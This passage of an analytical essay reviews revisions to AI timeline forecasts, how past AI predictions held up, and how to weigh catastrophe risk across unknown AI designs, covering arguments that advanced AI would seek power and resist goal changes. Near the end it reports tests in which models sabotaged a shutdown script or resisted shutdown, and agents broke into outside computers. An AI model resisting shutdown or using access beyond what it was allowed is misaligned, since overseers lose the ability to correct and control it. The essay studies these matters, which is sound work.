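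By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved the coding milestone forward to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons. After METR tested several new models and revised its set of tasks, he thought time horizons were doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. He had also thought that automating coding required an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he lowered the task length to one year. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. So about a third of the shift may have come from his judgement of how capable AI must be, which METR's measurements can't settle.

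In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of coding. They also estimated it in two other ways, from how much AI speeds up programmers and from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The group defines this as roughly the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

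Three months later, Eli Lifland and his colleagues all expected that milestone in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Their biggest reason was METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

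This revision follows evidence, and the milestone and nearly all the authors are the same, but it is unclear how much one uncertain measurement should change a forecast. Even if METR was right to attribute about 80% of the speed-up to AI, its range of 1.3 to 3 for the total implies an AI-driven speed-up of 1.24 to 2.6. The low end is barely above the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues used for May in one version of their calculation. Because the measurement is so rough, the fact that it had less than a 4% chance under the model is partly a reason to doubt the measurement.

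Lifland and colleagues ran several other calculations. A straight-line projection of AI's skill at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027, and a projection from the speed-ups that staff report in their own work gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7, gave February 2027. These methods use different mathematics but share much of their data, including METR's report and Anthropic's measurements of itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were unlikely to affect the main conclusions.

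Other forecasters also brought their dates forward, but not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also thought that much of the revision was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their acceleration for months. If he is right, part of the jump in November happened because forecasters had been slow to respond before then. The same newsletter reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AI might take over within six to twelve months.

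Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, wrote under a headline on the military news site Defense One that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The headline gives no probability, so forecasters who put the chance for 2027 at 10% and at 60% could both agree with it.

All the AI Futures Project's November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, and AI Impacts similarly asks its participants to assume that science continues without major disruption. Many of the people making these forecasts would like AI development to be slowed. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, and Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. If governments or companies slowed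 or stopped this work, human-level AI could arrive much later than these medians even if the forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

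## Whose past predictions about AI have held up?

Nearly everyone who predicted human-level AI by a date that has now passed was too early. But most forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 of how AI would do on particular tests were far too low, while those made for 2025 were fairly close.

### The founders

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

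The mathematician I. J. Good was more open about his uncertainty, but his dates failed too. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he predicted an explosive improvement in machine intelligence in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

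These forecasts often sound worse when retold. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources for Open Philanthropy and found that Simon's famous sentence comes from a passage about how people and machines would divide up work. Simon expected people to keep their comparative advantage in some manual jobs, some problem-solving and some face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant anything like human-level AI. But the context softens Simon's forecast about jobs more than his forecast about machines, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than elsewhere. Simon still wrote that machines would be technically capable of any work, and by 1980 they were far from it.

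Minsky may never have made his most quoted forecast. A 1970 article in Life magazine quotes him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years", but he denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article contains mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot which could barely get down a straight corridor could travel around the Moon for months. Minsky later said he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take from four to 400 years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found for this is from 1981.

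Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later still. The median answer, 20 to 50 years, was too early, since no such machine existed by 2022, but it was much longer than three to eight years.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, on a panel that warned against inflated expectations. A few prominent people, over about 15 years, therefore made most of the predictions behind the popular story that experts have been promising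 human-level AI in 20 years since the 1950s.

### The database of 95 predictions

The study by Armstrong and Sotala seems to support the popular story. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature for it and collected 257 predictions about AI since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year given a 50% probability. If someone had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

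Armstrong and Sotala then tested two common suspicions. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little sign of this, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away. They found weak support for this. Of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread.

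Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison between experts and others was invalid because it relied on the misread spreadsheet column described earlier. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

The groups did differ when Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by profession. According to figures published by AI Impacts, people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists put AI more than 75 years away in half of their predictions. AI researchers did so in 23% of theirs, and researchers working specifically on AGI in 8%. The groups' accuracy can't be compared until more of the predicted dates have passed.

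After the correction, every group except the outsiders still tended to predict AI in 10 to 25 years, but the sample is narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in an edited set came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of those futurists, and most of the interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. The 1972 survey, which had 67 respondents, also seems to appear in the database as a single prediction.

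Armstrong and Sotala took the resemblance between failed and open predictions as a sign that the open ones shared the same biases. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because only old or short-range predictions could have failed by 2012. A prediction made in 1990 for 2040, for example, would still have been open.

The pattern may simply show that forecasters didn't know. In a companion review of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) suggests that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because an earlier date would seem to require a known path and a later one would seem overconfident. He also estimated by eye that the median forecast had moved about one year later each year. Between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2024 surveys, however, researchers' expected date moved 19 years earlier.

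### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey also predicted when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, and many of those dates have passed. Alexander graded the predictions in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and was amazed by how well the researchers had done. For example, they correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

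The median date for 11 of the milestones had arrived by then. On Alexander's grading, AI had reached five of them, including winning at top-level poker, and had missed six, including folding laundry. That is about what good calibration looks like, because AI should reach roughly half the milestones by their median dates. AI had also reached six of the 21 milestones that researchers expected later. It had missed only one that they had been 90% sure it would reach by then, which was beating the best people at the video game Angry Birds.

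AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, mostly with different people, and the answers were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers' median date, eight of them outside the researchers' 90% range, and none arrived late. Some had already been reached before the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a question about something already done referred to something harder. That can't explain their errors on the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed, which they had put four to ten years away.

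Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, regardless of the year. "About six years" would have been a good answer for writing essays in 2016 but a bad one in 2022, so if he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky. The median shift in predicted dates between the surveys was three years. The dates would have moved six years later if respondents had only repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had held firm views about the dates and learned nothing new.

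The 2022 group did better on mathematics. The median forecast for when AI would match the best competitors in the Putnam, a very hard American university contest, was 2051 in 2016 and 2027 in 2022. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems, so the 2016 forecast now looks about 25 years too late. The median forecast for proving theorems worthy of the top journals moved from 2066 to 2037.

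### Contests with test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. A Google model reached 50.3%, a score they had not expected until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that 2025 prediction surprisingly bold.

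They also underestimated progress on MMLU, though by much less. Their forecasts for the two computer vision tests were within about four points, one too high and the other too low. Their errors were mainly about language models, especially in mathematics.

Some of the forecasters' overconfidence came from the website they used, which limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. One contestant explained this in the discussion of *AI forecasting one year in*, but he thought his range would very probably have excluded 50.3% even without the limit.

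Steinhardt added his own forecasts the following year, and he seems to have learned from the earlier round. He gave a 41% chance that the MATH score in June 2023 would be lower than the actual 69.6%, and a 66% chance that the MMLU score would be lower than the actual 86.4%, so both results were near the middle of what he expected. The other forecasters again expected too little progress.

By 2025 many more people had learned the same lesson. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions of 421 people with the best scores at the end of that year. The table sets some of them beside Steinhardt's first contest:

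| Test | Date of the score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |

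The 2025 forecasters expected substantial change. When the survey asked for predictions, the best FrontierMath score was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's newly announced o3. Their one large error was on Cybench, where they again underestimated progress, but they overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified.

### The Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects from AI to nuclear war spent four months making predictions and arguing about them in teams. Their predictions can be used to compare the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025.

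Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

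All four events depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who was wrong about that in 2022 would be wrong on every row. The table is therefore closer to evidence of one mistake than of four. Multiplying the ratios in the rows would imply that the experts' forecasts fitted the results about 65 times better, but that calculation requires the events to be independent.

The same experts don't look better informed about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Specialists may simply be optimistic about their own fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate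 technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, which makes the "no change" rule look better than it is. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. This agrees with Carie Mullins's older review of technology forecasts, cited by Muehlhauser, which found that extrapolating numerical trends usually worked better than asking experts.

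### Test scores and the world outside

The predictions in these contests were about what AI could do on a test. Predictions about how it would change people's work have more often been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Sam Altman suggested that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. That was also too early, at least for most companies.

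*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025, predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by the middle of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the best scores at the end of that year were 80.9% and 72.6%, so the first prediction was at least six months early and the second may have been slightly early. When the group graded its own predictions in early 2026, it judged that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace, though most of the scenario's descriptions of events were on track. The group had some freedom in how it graded itself, but the result on pace was unfavorable to it.

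At two-thirds of the scenario's pace, its two and a half years of events would take three and three-quarter years. This assumes a constant pace, but by November 2026 the group thought progress had sped up enough to bring its dates back to 2027.

Some predictions are hard to score because the forecaster set such a modest target. In August 2023 Dario Amodei said that human-level AI might be two or three years away, and three years have now passed. He meant a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in a conversation of an hour or so. Current models arguably meet that standard, but they fall well short of doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

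Most of the sceptics' failed predictions were that AI couldn't learn some specific thing. In January 2022 Yann LeCun gave the example of an object on a table. Everyone knows that if you push the table, the object moves with it, but he said that no text explains this, so not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn it. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in an essay that deep learning was hitting a wall. He was right that language models would go on making things up, but they improved greatly over the following years.

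Hubert Dreyfus has fared better than most critics. Muehlhauser expected to be unimpressed by Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI, but after reading it he thought it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that a digital computer could not do something when he meant that nobody could make it do so by programming rules. His criticism of the methods of his day has held up, but readers who thought it applied to all computers were misled.

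In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls people who bet their careers on AI about a decade ago. He thought it was a bad bet, and concedes that it succeeded beyond anything he had imagined. They deserve credit for seeing that AI would matter. But his examples are people who became influential because AI took off, which leaves out anyone who made an equally confident bet on a technology that failed. They could also judge that AI would be important without knowing when it would reach human level.

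### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently become good enough to compete with people at forecasting. Contests usually grade forecasts by Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and the lowest average wins. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 questions from Metaculus. The best models had better Brier scores than the crowd of human users but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

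A year later, AI systems had narrowed or closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI forecasters on questions about future values in public data and questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

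"Indistinguishable" doesn't mean equal here, because the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on the newer questions. It last collected their predictions in 2024, and it acknowledges that the estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this problem, comparing the test to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

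Metaculus has tested AI systems against its professional forecasters. The professionals won in each of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though in one the difference was not statistically significant. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, its leaderboard still showed them ahead of every individual system in the spring of 2026. The article also cautions against relying on studies that test a model on questions whose answers are already known, because the answers can leak into what the model reads. Later in 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, one of the site's seasonal tournaments, though a single win is partly luck and a program always has time to update its forecasts.

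These systems may soon be the best source of probabilities for next year's test scores. But nobody has scored their forecasts, or people's, over the decades needed to judge predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the questions with known answers so far were among the shortest-range ones.

### From two years to an event with no precedent

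A forecaster's good record on short-range predictions is limited evidence that they can predict the arrival of human-level AI, because they can be right about a trend and wrong about what it will lead to. Moravec correctly predicted when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's processing speed, but human-level AI didn't arrive when they did. Similarly, someone could predict every FrontierMath score to within a point without knowing what score, if any, would mean that AI can run a laboratory.

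The Persuasion Tournament compared participants' short-range accuracy with their beliefs about the long-run risks of catastrophe. Accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of these risks, so the accurate forecasters had no shared view that others would have had a reason to adopt. This could mean that short-range skill doesn't carry over to long-run predictions of catastrophe, or that 38 questions were too few to separate skilled participants from lucky ones.

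Long-range forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the tournament's forecasts with a survey of the same participants soon afterwards. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In the survey, the median was only 13% for AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. The definitions differ, and more people answered the survey. But about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, while about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, which is nearly the same date. Superforecasters have an excellent record on questions such as next year's elections, but they apparently had no settled view on when AGI would arrive.

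Short-range results are more useful for finding faults in a forecasting method. The low forecasts for MATH showed that people were underestimating language models, and Steinhardt corrected for this within a year. Ajeya Cotra's assumption about algorithms failed a similar check, and her critics could say exactly how much the error mattered. Such checks work only when forecasters state their assumptions, so it is harder to find the fault in a date given on instinct.

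Being right that something won't happen soon proves even less. In 2016 Muehlhauser confidently predicted that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years. He was right by any demanding definition, but so was everyone else who expected it later, including people who thought it would take centuries.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including some on economic effects such as the share of people in work. The results may show whether the superforecasters' caution served them better in predicting AI's effects than its test scores. Another question is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the two groups' probabilities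 for that outcome, 99% and 91%, will be too close to show which group understood AI better.

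## How can risk be assessed when the design of future systems is unknown?

Someone who doesn't know which design will produce human-level AI can still estimate the danger by averaging over the candidates. She gives each architecture a probability of getting there first, estimates how likely a catastrophe would be if it did, multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results:

total risk = P(A) × P(catastrophe if A) + P(B) × P(catastrophe if B) + …

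With invented numbers for three designs, the sum looks like this:

| Design | Chance that it comes first | Risk if it does | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 3.0% |
| B | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.5% |

Design C is a sixth as likely as design A but six times as dangerous, so it contributes just as much to the total risk. Someone who assessed only the most likely design would report a risk of 5%, less than half the total.

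The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so some of the weight belongs to designs that nobody has thought of. If design C stands for all of these, its 30% risk is a guess about systems no one can describe. The total risk would be 7.5% if that guess were changed to 0%, and 17.5% if it were changed to 100%. If unknown designs were given half the weight, the same change from 0% to 100% would raise the total by 50 percentage points. Experts disagree about how much weight to give them.

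The formula also treats the designs as alternatives, which they may not be. Language-model agents might invent the design that replaces them, and both could then run at the same time.

### Arguments meant to hold for any design

Estimating the risk from a system whose design is unknown requires an argument that doesn't depend on how the system works. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would have several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A system with a goal would tend to improve itself, protect the goal from alteration, avoid harm to itself and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. The argument assumes that the system seeks goals, so it doesn't cover every possible design.

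Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*. He argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, but that a wide range of final goals would lead to the same intermediate ones. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π would have reason to acquire more computers and avoid being switched off, because both would let it calculate more digits. Bostrom concluded that we might fear catastrophe as the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence, though he hedged this more than people usually remember.

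*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this claim for Markov decision processes, a simple mathematical model. The model has a finite list of states, a list of actions, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

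A small example shows how the proof works. An agent stands at a fork. Going left leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave, and going right lets it choose one of three other states and stay there. To maximize its long-run average reward, it should go to whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on the right. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal in three-quarters of cases, although nobody gave the agent a reason to value survival. With 999 states on the right, the share rises to 99.9%.

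Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best future reward the agent can get from there. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent settle in the better of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws.

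The theorem doesn't depend on neural networks or any other mechanism, which makes it attractive for judging unknown designs. But it assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, which even superhuman trained systems rarely do, and that it can see the full state of its world. The result about shutdown applies to agents that care about the long run, since an agent that cares only about its next step is as likely to go left as right. The environment also needs a certain symmetry, roughly that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. The proof counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but Turner and colleagues concede that real designers try to choose good reward functions, which makes some arrangements much more likely than others.

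*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later removed one of these assumptions, that the system acts optimally. It extends the result to systems that would pursue different outcomes if some parameter were changed. If such a system can bring about many more outcomes with power than without it, most settings of the parameter will direct the system towards an outcome that requires power.

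Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states that its prediction applies to trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". This condition may not hold, because training uses rewards to strengthen whatever behaviour came before them, which doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues reward. Turner stressed this in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target".

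### From useful to likely

Something can be useful for a goal without being worth pursuing. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a system whose only aim is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by improving itself or hoarding resources.

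In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the general claim by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. Each complete way the world could go gets a random value, independent of the others and with the same average. He proves that for any two plans, these desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. For example, the agent is as likely to prefer continuing to calculate π as it is to prefer getting rid of humanity first.

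This doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues, who compare one outcome with a set of outcomes. Gallow finds the same effect when he makes that comparison. If an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, the best of the ten will usually be among the nine, so an agent with random desires will prefer to wait nine times out of ten. But Gallow denies that a preference for more choices amounts to a preference for survival or power. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing opens up more possible plans, so an agent with random desires will usually prefer to play, even though it might die.

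Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's current desires and a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias against chance can be small. In one illustration, three acts have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, whereas without bias each would have a third. He concludes that the three biases together support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best.

His result is a serious problem for any argument that starts from complete ignorance of a system's goals. It is less informative about trained systems because, as Gallow recognises, training doesn't pick desires at random. Rewarding an agent for finishing long projects might produce aims that money, access and continued operation serve, or aims as narrow as fetching milk. Finding out which requires evidence about particular kinds of training, and nobody can collect that evidence for a design that doesn't exist.

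Other philosophers dispute different steps of the argument. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. Even if that is right about what rationality requires, an agent deciding today whether to let engineers change its goal tomorrow still has the goal today, and can foresee that the change will make achieving it less likely. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds that existing accounts don't adequately support the dangerous version of his claim.

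### Turning the assumptions into premises

Joe Carlsmith's argument for concern about AI is more explicit about the kind of system it requires. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, using a model of the world, to achieve objectives. And their model is good enough to show what gaining or losing power would lead to. He then estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

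| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do great damage, of over $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
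| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%. The sum over designs already assumes that somebody has built the system, so the relevant number is the product of the probabilities of the last five premises, which is about 8% on his original estimates.

Under Carlsmith's conditions, a system counts as a planner if people could predict its behaviour fairly well by treating it as one. It doesn't need an explicit list of goals or the ability to modify itself, it doesn't have to plan all the time, and it can consist of many parts that don't plan individually. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans in this sense but doesn't meet all the conditions, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet them either, unless it produces the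 plan to further some objective of its own.

The choice of design matters most for the second premise. Carlsmith lists reasons why companies might manage without such planners. Many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need them, specialised systems may be more efficient, and the danger of building them might put companies off. But planning is useful for much work, and training a planner may be the easiest way to get it done. Planning might also emerge in sufficiently sophisticated systems without anyone intending it.

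The neutral arguments therefore apply to an unknown design only if it is a planner of roughly this kind. Someone filling in the row for unknown designs has to estimate how likely that is, and then how likely such a planner is to have dangerous aims. The arguments are good reasons not to enter zero, but they don't provide a specific number.

### Bounded services, language-model agents and brain-like AI

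Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a future that might contain no such planner. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that a large collection of AI services could come to do everything people do. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so even AI research could become automatic without any single system pursuing a long-term goal of its own.

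If Drexler is right, Carlsmith's second premise is much less likely to be true and the risk of a system seizing power is lower, but other dangers remain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* separates misalignment, where an AI system pursues the wrong goals, from misuse and from systemic risks such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power. A service that helps design viruses is dangerous in the wrong hands even if it has no goals. Estimates of misuse and systemic risk therefore depend less on design than Omohundro's argument does, because these risks arise from what systems can do and how people use them.

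Critics of Drexler usually object that customers want agents. A manager who has to connect twenty services by hand will pay for a system that connects them for her. Services working together could also behave like a planner, as Carlsmith's definition allows. Products now on the market partly support both views. Companies sell agents that work for hours without supervision, but most of these agents still do one assigned task and then stop.

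Language-model agents have their own advantages and dangers. They learn a lot about what people want from human writing. Many of them also reason in ordinary language that an overseer can read, although this reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined the answer. Training the best ones takes enormous data centres, which few organisations can afford and which are hard to hide. But reinforcement learning can reward a model for anything that earns a high score, including cheating, and engineers still can't reliably read a model's aims from its billions of parameters.

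Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects human-level AI to come from a different, brain-like design. It would have a large learning system, like the cortex, that starts with almost no knowledge. A smaller steering system, like the hypothalamus and brainstem, would provide built-in signals that determine what counts as a reward for the learning system. Byrnes has suggested that once somebody discovers the right learning algorithm, such a machine might need so little computing power that it could run at human speed on something like a single gaming graphics card.

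A brain-like system would make almost every part of the assessment worse. Language models get much of their decent behaviour from imitating people, whereas a brain-like system would learn mainly by pursuing its built-in rewards, and nobody knows which rewards would make it care about anyone. Byrnes expects such a system to be ruthless by default. Carlsmith mentions several obstacles for an AI system that seeks power, including getting enough computing power and operating unnoticed, but these would be much smaller for a system that could copy itself onto an ordinary computer. Brain-like systems might also go from impressing nobody to outperforming everyone in very little time.

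Byrnes's view depends on an algorithm that nobody has found. The brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on about 20 watts, but not that a graphics card can run it. His design may therefore deserve only a small weight. Leaving it out would still be a mistake, for the same reason that design C matters in the example.

### What people feared and what has happened

Before language models, writers about AI risk often illustrated it with machines that took instructions too literally. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. Current models would understand that nobody wants this. Some of these writers reply that they were never worried about understanding, because a machine could understand what its makers meant and still pursue a different goal. That is a fair reply, but a model that understands ordinary instructions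 is still much easier to direct than many people expected.

People used to debate whether an AI system confined to an isolated computer could persuade someone to let it out. Companies instead connected their models to the internet almost as soon as the models were useful, because customers wanted them to search the web and run programs.

Some of the predicted behaviour has appeared, mostly in tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 mathematics problems and warned it that its computer would soon shut down. The model sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script so that it could finish the problems. Gemini also resisted in this test, but researchers at Google DeepMind found that it complied once the instructions said clearly that the shutdown took priority. This suggests that Gemini, at least, resisted more because the instructions were unclear than because it was trying to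 survive. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking skill.

These cases support a modest version of the neutral arguments. Staying switched on and getting more access are useful for many tasks, and capable systems sometimes pursue them without permission. But the known cases mostly look like attempts to complete a task or score well on it, so they are weak evidence that today's systems have the lasting, large-scale aims that Carlsmith's fifth premise seems to need. The absence of clear cases of such aims is only limited reassurance, because a system that had them might also behave well while people could still correct it.

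All of this is evidence about language-model agents. If someone halved their estimate of design A's risk because of it, from 5% to 2.5%, the total would fall from 10.5% to 9%, because the other two rows wouldn't change. People who treat good behaviour by current models as evidence about AI in general assume that the next design will be similar.

### Is it too early to prepare?

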